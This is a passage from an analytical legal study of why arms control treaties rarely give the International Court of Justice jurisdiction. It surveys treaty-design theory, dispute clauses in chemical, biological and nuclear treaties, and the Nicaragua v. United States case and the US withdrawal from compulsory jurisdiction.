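Guzman argues that states often find it difficult to settle before a court rules. Voters may see a compromise as surrender, whereas a government that loses in court can blame the judges. If settling were easy, a court clause would do no harm, because the two states would settle every case and avoid the harm from a ruling.

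### Agreements that enforce themselves

Governments need a court less when each can punish the other's breach by abandoning the treaty. If Arland limits its missiles only because Bremia does the same, Arland can respond to a breach by Bremia by building more. Game theorists have shown that this threat can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer, as long as the states keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future.

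Suppose a ten-year arms treaty is worth 10 a year to each side, or 100 to each over its full term. Arland could cheat and gain 30 a year until Bremia found out and withdrew, after which neither would gain anything. Arland would get only 30 if Bremia found out after one year, less than the 100 from complying, but 120 if Bremia took four years.

Quick detection matters more than a judgment. If Bremia waited about four years for an ICJ judgment before withdrawing, Arland would benefit overall from violating the treaty, even if Bremia had detected the violation on the first day. Koremenos points out that the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union contained many detailed verification rules.

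The threat of withdrawal also fails if the first breach does irreversible harm. If Arland uses its hidden missiles to destroy Bremia's forces, Bremia has nothing left to withhold. A court could not help much either, unless it acted before the attack.

When a treaty has many parties, states have difficulty punishing only the violator. If one of fifty states breaks a ban on a weapon and the others respond by abandoning the ban, they hurt one another as well as the violator. Each would also rather let another state bear the burden of responding. Koremenos adds that a large group is more likely to include a government too weak to detect a breach or respond to it.

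A court has most to offer in a treaty with many parties, because a public finding identifies the violator and lets the other members act against it without giving up the treaty. Guzman also expects more dispute settlement clauses in these treaties because the members benefit from learning which of them they cannot trust, which partly offsets the violator's loss of reputation. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that states do hand more authority to outside bodies as the number of parties rises. But the prediction fits the ICJ poorly today. Fontanelli found that the few recent treaties with a clause giving it jurisdiction have few parties and a narrow subject, like the museum agreement.

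### Whether the theory can be wrong

Koremenos gives three possible reasons why a treaty lacks a provision. The parties may not need it, something else may serve the same purpose, or they may need it but prefer to handle the matter informally. She puts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in the last group, arguing that its members understood that violators would be punished even though the text does not provide for it. A critic can fairly object that these three explanations could account for any missing clause, so none could count as evidence against the theory.

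Guzman and Koremenos seem to disagree about how the incentive to cheat affects treaty design. In his model, a greater gain from cheating makes a clause less likely, while she finds that an incentive to cheat makes one more likely. They could both be right, because a court is unnecessary when states have no incentive to cheat, can deter cheating when the incentive is moderate, and cannot when it is very strong. But Koremenos's coders recorded only whether an incentive to cheat was present, not how strong it was, so her data cannot show whether clauses become rarer again when the incentive is very strong, as it probably is for the most important security treaties.

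Koremenos responds to the charge of fitting the theory to the facts by making predictions and then checking them. Using the parties' problems as recorded by coders, the number of parties and the issue area, she estimated which of the 234 agreements should contain formal punishments, and was right about 85% of them. Guessing that none did would have been right 67% of the time. But she tested the estimates on the same agreements she had used to make them, and her coders had to work out the parties' problems partly from the treaties. Economic agreements were also more likely than security agreements to contain punishments, even when the coders had recorded the same problems. Something else about security keeps formal enforcement out, and sovereignty costs are an obvious candidate.

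Another objection is that powerful states get the design they want. Allee and Elsig (2014) describe this as a rival to the view that design follows the parties' shared problems, and say that the evidence for the shared-problems view is mostly selected cases or very simple statistics. There is good evidence of bargaining over investment treaties. Allee and Peinhardt (2010), in *Delegating Differences*, examined nearly 1,500 of them and traced whether the treaties allowed arbitration at a World Bank centre to bargaining between the investors' home government and the host government. But Koremenos found that states were no more or less likely to delegate authority when a superpower was a party. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because a superpower can sign a treaty with a court clause and exempt itself by a reservation.

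The theory also does not explain why states stopped putting ICJ clauses into major treaties, since weapons were as dangerous and cheating as tempting in the decades when they still did so. Fontanelli tentatively suggests that they stopped because applicants have become bolder at fitting disputes into clauses that respondents had thought harmless. When the Soviet Union dropped its reservations to such clauses in human rights treaties, the Italian lawyer Benedetto Conforti remarked that there could hardly be disputes with it on these matters, but Georgia and Ukraine later used the clauses to sue Russia. Fontanelli cautions that he has found only a correlation, and that applicants may instead be stretching old clauses because states no longer write new ones.

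## What arms control treaties say about disputes

Suppose Bremia and Arland both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, and Bremia suspects Arland of hiding a nerve agent plant. Bremia can ask Arland for an explanation, which Arland must give within ten days. It can request a surprise inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. It can also press the full membership to suspend Arland's rights under the treaty. But it cannot take Arland to the ICJ unless Arland agrees.

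Vermeer and Akande examined 239 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General and found that none of those on disarmament gives the Court compulsory jurisdiction. None even has an opt-in clause, under which only states that make an extra declaration can sue or be sued. A few treaties on nuclear energy, nuclear material and nuclear terrorism do give the Court some jurisdiction.

| Treaty | Provision on disputes | Can one party sue alone? |
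|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None | No |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties | Joint commissions | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Consultation; complaint to the Security Council | No |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Consultation and peaceful means | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Court by mutual consent; advisory opinions | No |
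| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Negotiation, arbitration, then the Court | Yes, unless either side has opted out |
| Convention on physical protection of nuclear material (1980) | Negotiation, then arbitration or the Court | Yes, unless either side has opted out |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956) | Negotiation, then the Court | Yes |

### Treaties without a disputes clause

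The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no article on disputes. Each member without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that lets inspectors check that it is not diverting material to make them. The IAEA's model for these agreements provides for binding arbitration, but excludes disputes over a finding by the agency's Board that it cannot verify that no material has been diverted. Arbitrators could therefore settle a dispute over the cost of inspections, but not one over the finding most likely to bring a state before the Security Council.

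Under their bilateral treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, took complaints to joint bodies such as the Standing Consultative Commission, the Special Verification Commission and the Bilateral Consultative Commission. These bodies could act only if both sides agreed.

Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention requires members to consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets a member complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. *Article XII* (Sims 1999), a paper on a proposed addition to the treaty, treats both articles as relevant to accusations of cheating but counts neither as a dispute settlement article. Consultation under Article V involves no outside decision-maker, and any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation under Article VI.

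*The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) surveys 236 treaties. Among the disarmament treaties surveyed, only the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons and its protocols lack a disputes clause. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang were surprised by the omission because disarmament treaties impose heavy obligations and seem bound to cause disputes. The convention's negotiating records do not explain it.

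### Going to court by mutual consent

Article XIV of the CWC requires states in a dispute to consult and to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including the treaty's own bodies and, "by mutual consent", the ICJ. The Executive Council can offer to mediate, call on the parties to start a settlement procedure, and recommend a time limit for it. Article VI of the Test Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, is almost identical.

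Two states can always sign a special agreement to go to the Court, so a clause that requires mutual consent adds little. Canada and the United States criticized a proposal to put such a clause in the racial discrimination convention. Vermeer and Akande note that a clause has slightly more effect if it says the parties "shall" refer their dispute, because it may then oblige them to negotiate a special agreement. Article XIV merely lists the Court as an option.

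Some treaties older than the Chemical Weapons Convention also require every party to a dispute to consent before it goes to the Court. They include the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Fontanelli observes that the 2008 convention on cluster munitions only mentions the Court as a possibility. Article 11 of the nuclear weapons ban treaty does not mention the Court, and refers only to negotiation and other peaceful means under the UN Charter.

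The CWC and the Test Ban Treaty offer one route to the Court that the accused state cannot block alone. Their Executive Councils and their conferences of all members may ask the Court for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question. The question must fall within the organization's activities, and the UN General Assembly must authorize the request. Sims explains that this authorization is needed because the UN Charter lets only the General Assembly and the Security Council request opinions without permission.

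If Arland argues that its plant makes only riot control agents, the Council could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether the treaty allows them for Arland's stated purpose. Bremia could not request one by itself, because the request must come from the Council, which needs a two-thirds majority to decide a matter of substance. Advisory opinions matter most for disputes between a member and the organization, which Article XIV also covers. Only states can be parties to a case before the Court, so an advisory opinion is the only way to bring such a dispute before it.

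### How negotiators arrived at Article XIV

States began discussing a ban on chemical weapons in 1961 and negotiating it under a formal mandate in 1983. In June 1992 the chairman of the negotiating committee produced a complete draft and explained it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He listed the article on settling disputes among those that delegates had agreed on, at least tentatively. They were still divided over details of surprise inspections, the monitoring of ordinary chemical plants, and export controls between members. No government held up the treaty to get compulsory jurisdiction.

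The negotiators had a harder problem with Russia, whose foreign minister had warned in February 1992 that the country might not be able to destroy its chemical weapons within the planned ten years. The chairman's solution kept the deadline but let the Executive Council adjust the intermediate targets, and let the conference of all members extend the deadline in return for extra reporting and inspection. For governments that wanted Russia in the treaty, this was more useful than a court, which could only have told Russia whether it was in breach.

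Governments argued openly about the Court in negotiations on other subjects. Vermeer and Akande report that in the 1970s and 1980s Western states, including the United States, generally supported giving the Court compulsory jurisdiction in new treaties, while many developing and socialist states opposed it. At a 1978 conference, Somalia's delegate called the Court an "anachronism" created to apply the law of European colonial powers. Mali said that developing countries could not accept judgments that took no account of their opinions.

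Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang link this hostility to the South West Africa judgment of 1966. That judgment cannot fully explain it, because India had already complained at a conference in 1963 that the Court's judges did not represent the world's legal systems equally, and said that some states doubted the Court's impartiality.

By 1992 the United States had also turned against such clauses. Vermeer and Akande find that after losing to Nicaragua in 1986, it very rarely accepted the Court's jurisdiction in new treaties, most recently in a 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives. The clause had therefore lost its most powerful sponsor as the chemical weapons talks were ending. This probably helps explain why delegates agreed so easily to require mutual consent, although the only evidence is the timing.

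In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to draft a protocol to strengthen it. Sims found that by 1999 the protocol's disputes article closely followed those of the CWC and the Test Ban Treaty and was "largely uncontroversial". Negotiators had yet to settle whether states in a dispute must, or only may, tell the new organization's council about their talks. They moved the requirement of mutual agreement so that it covered every form of outside help, not just the Court. They also dropped the council's power to recommend a time limit, which CWC negotiators had included after "bitter experience" of delay in unrelated disputes. Sims wanted that power restored. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, mainly because of its inspection and declaration rules, and it never came into force.

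### Nuclear treaties that give access to the Court

Article XVII of the IAEA Statute refers disputes about the Statute to the Court if negotiation does not settle them, unless the parties agree on another method. The article has no opt-out. The constitution of the World Health Organization has a very similar clause, which Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang read as allowing one side to refer a dispute without the other's consent. Such clauses peaked in the 1950s, when even the Soviet Union accepted a few, mostly in treaties that founded international organizations.

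The 1980 convention on physical protection requires states to guard nuclear material and to punish its theft. Under Article 17, if negotiation fails to settle a dispute, either party may take it to arbitration or to the Court. IAEA members concluded two conventions in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, that offer the same choice. One covers warning other states of a nuclear accident, and the other covers helping with its effects. The nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 is more restrictive. Under Article 23, a state must first try to negotiate and then request arbitration. It can go to the Court only if the two sides fail to agree within six months on how to organize the arbitration.

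None of these treaties covers what governments do with their own nuclear weapons. The physical protection convention originally applied only to nuclear material for peaceful purposes, mostly during international transport. The nuclear terrorism convention deals with private criminals, and Article 4 excludes the question of whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Vermeer and Akande suggest that governments accept the Court more readily in treaties of this kind because the crimes are usually committed by people outside the state and threaten its authority.

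In 2019, in Ukraine's case against Russia, the Court held that the terrorist financing convention covers offences by state officials as well as by private individuals. The nuclear terrorism convention is similar, so a government whose officials passed nuclear material to an armed group might face a suit under it.

Many of the states with the most at stake have opted out. China and India excluded the Court's jurisdiction under both the physical protection and nuclear terrorism conventions, and Pakistan excluded it under the physical protection convention. The United States accepted the physical protection convention's clause in 1982, before Nicaragua sued it. When it joined an amendment to that convention in 2015, it excluded disputes about the amendment. It also opted out of the nuclear terrorism convention's clause that year. Because these exclusions are reciprocal, none of these states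 can sue under a clause it has excluded. The Court has never given judgment under any of these treaties.

### What accusers did instead

In 1997 members of the Biological Weapons Convention met under Article V because Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had sprayed the island with a crop-eating insect. The chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion. The procedure was used for the second time in 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States and Ukraine were running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. *The international settlement of disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* treats this as a dispute over how the treaty applies. When the meeting failed to reach agreement, Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain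 and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

The treaty gave neither accuser a way to compel the United States to appear before the Court. They could only take their complaints to a meeting that had to reach consensus or to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have had more ways to pursue accusations of violations. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury and asked the treaty's organization, the OPCW, to test samples. Its laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical but did not say who had used it. After OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, the conference of members voted in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. No members have gone to the Court under Article XIV, in these cases or any others.

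Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria at the ICJ in 2023 under the compromissory clause of the UN Convention against Torture, and included its chemical attacks among the abuses they alleged. The Court can therefore decide whether Syria broke the torture convention, but not whether it broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have preferred to bargain over missed deadlines. The United States and Russia failed to destroy their chemical weapons by the final deadline in 2012. The other members let them continue the destruction, with additional reporting, under what *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) calls an "informal noncompliance procedure". Neither country had hidden its stocks, and a court judgment would not have sped up their destruction.

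IAEA members have always been able to take disputes about the agency's Statute to the Court under Article XVII, but they too have kept their disputes in political bodies. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Iran maintained that the Board had no legal basis for doing so, but did not use Article XVII to sue any of the states responsible. The lack of a clause giving the Court jurisdiction therefore cannot be the only reason that weapons disputes seldom reach it.

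### The decline of new clauses

The Court keeps a list of treaties that mention its jurisdiction. Vermeer and Akande compared that list with their own sample of major multilateral treaties. They counted a treaty if it gave one party any way to sue another, even through an opt-in clause.

| Decade | Treaties on the Court's list | Sampled treaties with a clause | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
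| 1950s | 101 | 14 of 31 | 45% |
| 1960s | 61 | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| 1970s | 32 | 7 of 35 | 20% |
| 1980s | 11 | 7 of 31 | 23% |
| 1990s | 23 | 21 of 50 | 42% |
| 2000s | 11 | 14 of 35 | 40% |
| 2010s | 0 | 5 of 16 | 31% |

The Court's list of treaties that give it jurisdiction is incomplete, but new ones have become rarer. Much of the decline is in treaties between two states. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments signed many treaties on friendship and commerce and on consular relations, and these commonly gave the Court jurisdiction. Investment treaties, which rely on arbitration, later replaced the friendship and commerce treaties, and a multilateral convention made two-state consular treaties largely unnecessary. Many jurisdiction clauses disappeared because governments stopped making these kinds of treaties, so their disappearance is weak evidence of what governments thought of the Court.

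The percentages overstate the recovery in the 1990s, because many of the new clauses are opt-in clauses in environmental treaties, and very few states opt in. Only four of the 34 parties to one protocol on heavy metals had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. All five clauses from the 2010s are of this type.

Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang reach a much lower number, finding only one treaty from 1990 onward that sends disputes to the Court, a 2008 protocol on road transport. They classified each clause by the first outside body it names, so a clause that provides for arbitration first and the Court second counts as arbitration, and they counted opt-in clauses separately. Their survey also shows that governments still accept outside settlement. Of the 178 treaties with a disputes clause, 140 let one party bring in a third party without the other's consent. Arbitration comes first in 43% of those and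 the Court in 24%. Another 16% provide for conciliation, which does not bind the parties.

Fontanelli names the 2006 convention on enforced disappearance as the latest multilateral treaty with a clause giving the Court jurisdiction, although his notes list a 2010 convention on crimes against civil aviation that follows the same model. He sees the near halt in new clauses as a sign that states lack confidence in compulsory jurisdiction. One of his exceptions counts against that reading. In 2018 Greece and North Macedonia gave the Court jurisdiction over their agreement on North Macedonia's name, even though Greece had lost a case in 2011 under the clause in their previous agreement.

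The halt was also temporary. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for negotiation, then arbitration, then the Court, and lets parties opt out. Ten of twelve earlier treaties on crime and criminal justice, from 1989 to 2005, had such a clause, but the CWC and the Test Ban Treaty, from the same period, did not. Whether a treaty has one evidently depends on its subject as well as its date.

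### Sovereignty, substitutes and habit

The nuclear terrorism convention gives states access to the Court and the Test Ban Treaty does not, though both concern nuclear explosives. Only the Test Ban Treaty restricts what governments do with their own explosives, so the contrast is good evidence for Abbott and Snidal's argument about sovereignty costs. It is also evidence against the idea that nuclear matters are too technical or too political for judges, since several treaties let judges hear disputes about nuclear material.

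Concerns about losing sovereignty do not easily explain the missing opt-in clauses, since such a clause would not bind a government that declined to opt in. Military powers may have wanted to avoid pressure to opt in, or supporters of the Court may have thought a clause that would go unused was not worth requesting. The omission is even harder to explain in the nuclear weapons ban, because no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations and the states that did were giving up weapons they did not have. Fontanelli argues that these states cared more about gaining members than about access to a court. This is plausible, since the treaty's supporters hope that nuclear-armed states will one day join.

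Vermeer and Akande point out that disarmament treaties often provide for reporting and inspection instead of a court. This explanation fits the Chemical Weapons Convention well, but not the Biological Weapons Convention, which has neither inspectors nor access to the Court. Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons that nobody could reliably check. A reluctance to let outsiders examine their defence laboratories would explain why they left out both inspections and the Court.

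Habit probably also explains part of the pattern. Negotiators took much of the Test Ban Treaty's disputes article from the CWC, and the drafters of the biological weapons protocol used both as models. An article that nobody contests is easy to copy when delegates are busy arguing about inspections. Several treaties with the same weak clause may therefore reflect one decision that later drafters copied, and a study that counts each treaty as a separate choice will overstate the evidence for whatever explanation it favours.

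## Nicaragua v. United States and the American withdrawal

The lawsuit that turned the United States against court clauses in new treaties arose from a war that it was sponsoring in Central America.

In 1979 the left-wing Sandinistas overthrew the Somoza family, which had ruled Nicaragua for more than forty years with American support. Former soldiers of the old regime and other opponents of the new government formed the contras, a rebel force that attacked Nicaragua from bases in Honduras. The United States armed, trained and paid them, and in 1983 and 1984 its agents also mined Nicaraguan harbours. Washington said it was helping to defend El Salvador and other neighbours, where Nicaragua was supporting rebels.

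On 4 April 1984 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that Nicaragua had proposed. Two days later the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, notified the UN Secretary-General that the United States was changing its 1946 declaration accepting the optional clause. The declaration would not apply for two years, starting immediately, to disputes with any Central American state or arising from events in Central America. Nicaragua filed its application on 9 April.

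In May 1984 the Court ordered the United States, as a provisional measure, to stop blocking or endangering access to Nicaragua's ports. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, voted for that part of the order. Both governments then argued about jurisdiction, and the Court ruled on 26 November.

### Whether Nicaragua had accepted the Court

To use the optional clause, Nicaragua had to show that it had also accepted the clause. It relied on a 1929 declaration that "unconditionally" accepted the jurisdiction of the Permanent Court, the ICJ's predecessor. But it also had to ratify the treaty establishing that court by sending a document to the League of Nations. Its parliament approved ratification in 1935, and in 1939 the government telegraphed that the document would follow. The League had no record of receiving it. Nicaragua's representative suggested in 1984 that wartime attacks on shipping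 might explain this, but he did not claim that the declaration had ever bound Nicaragua to the Permanent Court.

Article 36(5) of the ICJ's Statute carries over declarations made for the old court that are "still in force". The United States argued that a declaration that had never been binding could not still be in force. The International Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning as follows:

1. The declaration was valid when Nicaragua made it, although it would bind Nicaragua only after ratification.
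2. It had no time limit, so it had not expired by 1945.
3. The French text of Article 36(5) covers declarations made for a period that has not yet expired, and neither language version contains the word "binding".
4. The drafters wanted to keep all the progress that states had made towards compulsory jurisdiction.
5. Nicaragua ratified the UN Charter in 1945, and with it the new Statute, which supplied the missing step.

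As an independent ground, the judges took Nicaragua's silence as consent. For nearly forty years the Court's yearbooks and UN publications had listed it as bound by compulsory jurisdiction, and it had never objected.

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*, the Japanese judge Shigeru Oda answered that ratification was more than a formality. The Permanent Court's registry had listed Nicaragua among the states that had signed the optional clause but not among those bound by it. Oda also found that the French delegate who proposed the wording in 1945 had told the conference that he was improving the phrasing, not changing the substance. That statement badly weakens the Court's argument from the French text.

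Schwebel's dissent attacked the argument from silence (International Court of Justice, 1984). He wrote that Nicaragua had never said it was bound, and had avoided saying so when Honduras raised the question in an earlier dispute. The United States produced a 1943 report from its ambassador that Nicaragua was not bound, and a record of a 1955 meeting at which Nicaragua's ambassador indicated the same. The majority thought these documents too slight to outweigh decades of official listings.

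The dissenters have the better argument on Article 36(5), because lawyers ordinarily say that an obligation is in force when it binds someone. The argument from silence is fairer to Nicaragua, which could reasonably trust the Court's own yearbooks, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a state accepts the clause by depositing a declaration. This part of the judgment is the most troubling for a government worried about judges exceeding its consent, because the United States had consented to jurisdiction only in disputes with states that had accepted "the same obligation", and the Court was generous in deciding that Nicaragua had done so.

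### The promise of six months' notice

The American declaration was to remain in force until six months after the United States gave notice to terminate it, but Shultz sent his letter only three days before Nicaragua filed its case. Nicaragua conceded that if the letter took effect at once, the optional clause gave the Court no jurisdiction.

The United States argued that it had only modified the declaration, whereas the notice period applied to termination. The Court found that the letter partly and temporarily withdrew American consent, and that the promise of notice covered any such change. The United States was free to alter or end its declaration, but it owed the notice to every other state that had accepted the clause.

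The United States then invoked reciprocity. It argued that Nicaragua could withdraw its declaration overnight, because the declaration contained no notice period, and that the United States must have the same freedom towards Nicaragua. The Court replied that reciprocity applies to the scope and substance of what states accept, including their reservations, and not to how a declaration begins or ends. A state cannot use it to escape a condition in its own declaration. The judges also doubted that Nicaragua could withdraw overnight. A state that withdraws from a treaty with no withdrawal clause must give reasonable notice, and they thought the same should probably apply to declarations, and that three days would not be enough.

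Schwebel considered this unequal because he believed Nicaragua could have withdrawn immediately. But under the American view, the promise of six months' notice would have been worthless to any state whose own declaration did not mention notice. A notice period matters most when a government expects a lawsuit, which is also when it most wants to withdraw. This ruling held the United States to terms it had chosen, and it is the firmest part of the judgment.

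### The friendship treaty

Nicaragua also invoked a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that it had signed with the United States in 1956. The treaty's compromissory clause gave the Court jurisdiction over any dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application that diplomacy had not settled. Nicaragua said that the mining and the attacks violated, among other things, its right to free commerce and navigation.

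The United States objected that Nicaragua had not mentioned the treaty in its application and had never raised it in negotiations. The Court held that an applicant may add a basis for jurisdiction later if this does not turn the dispute into a different one. It also saw no point in making Nicaragua file a new case over a treaty it was plainly entitled to invoke. Oda reluctantly accepted the treaty as a basis for jurisdiction, fearing that the Court might seem to be inviting a case "through the back door". He wanted jurisdiction limited to breaches of specific articles.

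| Question | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction under the optional clause | 11–5 | Ago, Jennings, Mosler, Oda, Schwebel |
| Jurisdiction under the 1956 treaty | 14–2 | Ruda, Schwebel |
| Jurisdiction on at least one basis | 15–1 | Schwebel |
| Admissibility of the application | 16–0 | None |

If the five judges who dissented on the optional clause had prevailed, the United States would still have had to answer a narrower case about trade and shipping. A government that withdraws its declaration remains open to this kind of suit until it also ends or amends the older treaties that give the Court jurisdiction.

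### Whether a court could hear a case about a war

The vote on admissibility concerned objections similar to Acheson's. The United States argued that the Court should refuse the case even if it had jurisdiction, because dealing with armed conflict was the Security Council's responsibility and a ruling during the fighting would impair the right of self-defence. It added that judges could not establish facts that were still changing, or settle a conflict in which Nicaragua's neighbours were involved but were not parties to the case. Regional peace talks, known as the Contadora process, were already under way.

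The Court answered that the UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. Self-defence is a right under the Charter, so it has a legal side that judges can examine. A claimant that cannot prove a fact loses on that point, but the difficulty of proof is no reason to reject the case in advance. The judges also recalled that in the 1950s the United States had itself brought seven cases to the Court over attacks on its military aircraft.

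No judge accepted the American argument. Even Schwebel, who thought that the Court had no jurisdiction at all, voted that the application was admissible.

### The walkout and the end of the declaration

On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the case. A December 1984 draft of the announcement is in *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, a file of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The draft called the conflict "an inherently political problem" and the judgment an overreach. It also complained that the Court had not given El Salvador a hearing before refusing its request to intervene, and said that the American defence depended on secret intelligence.

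The same file contains a Justice Department memorandum of 10 January advising that American law allowed the President to stop taking part in the case, and that Nicaragua would probably continue without the United States, as the Court's Statute allows. On 22 January Nicaragua asked to continue, and the International Court of Justice (1985) gave the United States until 31 May to file its defence on the merits, but the United States filed nothing.

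On 7 October 1985 Shultz gave notice that the United States was ending its declaration altogether. This time it observed the six-month notice period, so the declaration lapsed on 7 April 1986. Michael Glennon (1987), in *Constitutional Issues in Terminating U.S. Acceptance of Compulsory Jurisdiction*, thought a constitutional challenge to the decision would probably fail. The withdrawal did not stop Nicaragua's case, because a state cannot remove the Court's jurisdiction over a case once the applicant has filed it.

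The Court gave its judgment on the merits on 27 June 1986, after the United States had declined to contest the evidence. It rejected the American claim of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three, with Schwebel, Oda and the British judge Robert Jennings dissenting. By the same margin, it held that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting the contras, and had unlawfully used force by mining Nicaraguan harbours and attacking Nicaraguan ports. It also found that the United States had breached the friendship treaty, despite the treaty's security exception, and ordered it to stop and to pay compensation, which it never paid.

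### The Vandenberg reservation and customary law

The Court made these findings on the use of force without applying the UN Charter because the American declaration contained a reservation, named after Senator Arthur Vandenberg, that limited its jurisdiction. The reservation excluded "disputes arising under a multilateral treaty" from the Court's jurisdiction unless every party to the treaty "affected by the decision" was also a party to the case, or the United States specially agreed.

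The United States said that a ruling would affect Honduras, Costa Rica and El Salvador, none of which was a party to the case. In 1984 the Court postponed the question because it could not tell which states a decision would affect until it knew roughly what it would decide. In 1986 it found that El Salvador would be affected, because the United States claimed to be defending it. By eleven votes to four, the judges applied the reservation and set aside Nicaragua's claims under the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States.

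The Court could still apply customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Nicaragua had claimed breaches of custom as well as treaties. The Court held that the ban on force exists in both, and that a customary rule still applies after states write it into a treaty.

The wording of the reservation supports the Court, because it mentions only disputes under treaties. The two sides also broadly agreed that custom and the Charter contained the same basic rules on force. The judges still treated custom as distinct from the Charter. They found, for example, that custom does not require a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council, although the Charter does.

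The United States argued that Nicaragua's customary claims merely paraphrased its treaty claims, and that its evidence of custom consisted of UN resolutions restating the Charter. Jennings argued in his 1986 dissent that because almost every state belongs to the United Nations, states that refrain from force may simply be keeping to the Charter, so their conduct is little evidence of a separate customary rule. The United States also said that the reservation was meant to prevent judges from deciding part of a dispute among several states while some of them were absent. A ruling under custom creates the same problem, because it affected El Salvador no less than a ruling under the treaties would have.

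The Court replied that the neighbours could protect themselves by intervening or by suing Nicaragua. This only partly answers the objection, because the Court had rejected El Salvador's attempt to intervene at the jurisdiction stage, although it allowed for a later attempt. On balance, the Court followed the wording of the reservation but gave the United States almost none of the protection it had wanted.

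A government can avoid this outcome by excluding disputes by subject instead of by the source of the law. Canada excluded disputes over its measures against fishing vessels in the north-west Atlantic, so Spain could not use customary law to get its case heard. The holding also poses less of a risk to governments in arms control than in cases about force. If a treaty limits each side to 500 missiles, no customary rule sets the same limit, so an applicant that cannot rely on the treaty has no equivalent claim under custom.

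### The State Department's reasons

One of several reasons the State Department gave in October 1985 for ending the declaration was that few states had followed the American example. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985) quotes the department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, calling the declaration part of an "experiment that has not worked". He said that more than half of UN members had already accepted the Court's jurisdiction when the United States did so in 1946. That was slightly too high by the Court's own count for 1945, but the share had certainly fallen below a third by 1985.

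Although the low number of acceptances was disappointing, it was a weak reason to withdraw. A state that has not accepted the clause cannot use it to sue the United States. It could accept the clause a day or two before suing, but the United Kingdom had already protected itself against this by refusing suits from states that had accepted for less than twelve months. The United States had also set a weaker example than the State Department implied. The Connally reservation, named after Senator Tom Connally, excluded matters within American domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". According to the law professor Thomas Franck, this self-judging reservation persuaded many governments that the United States did not take the Court seriously.

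The department also complained that the United States had never been able to use its declaration to bring another state before the Court, but had been sued three times. Anthony D'Amato (1986), in an article urging the United States to make a new declaration under the optional clause, called this misleading. The United States had considered suing several times, but feared that the other side would invoke the Connally reservation against it. This had already happened after Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner carrying Americans in 1955. The United States sued in 1957, but dropped the case after Bulgaria invoked the reservation. The complaint is therefore accurate about the results, but their main cause was the reservation, which the United States could have withdrawn on its own. The record does show that the United States would lose little by leaving, especially as its most important victory,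 over Iran in the hostages case, rested on treaties.

The third complaint was that Nicaragua had used the Court politically and that the Court had let it. President Reagan spoke of "a political weapon", a phrase quoted in *Rocking the Rule of Law*, a Los Angeles Times editorial critical of the withdrawal. *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (Douglas Ende, 1986) describes distrust of the judges as perhaps the main reason for the decision. The December 1984 draft of the walkout announcement stressed that eleven of the sixteen judges came from countries that did not accept compulsory jurisdiction, and two came from the Warsaw Pact.

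The votes give this complaint some support. All five judges who rejected jurisdiction under the optional clause came from the United States or its wealthy allies (Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany), while most of the majority came from developing or communist countries. This fits Posner and de Figueiredo's finding that judges tend to favour states about as rich as their own. But without the Polish and Soviet judges the majority would still have been nine to five. The judges also did not simply follow their governments' attitude to the clause, since Italy and West Germany had not accepted it and their judges sided with the United States.

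The merits judgment is also hard to explain as a political verdict. The Court refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington controlled the operations in which they occurred. Schwebel and Jennings also joined the majority in finding that the United States broke the law by failing to warn shipping about its mines.

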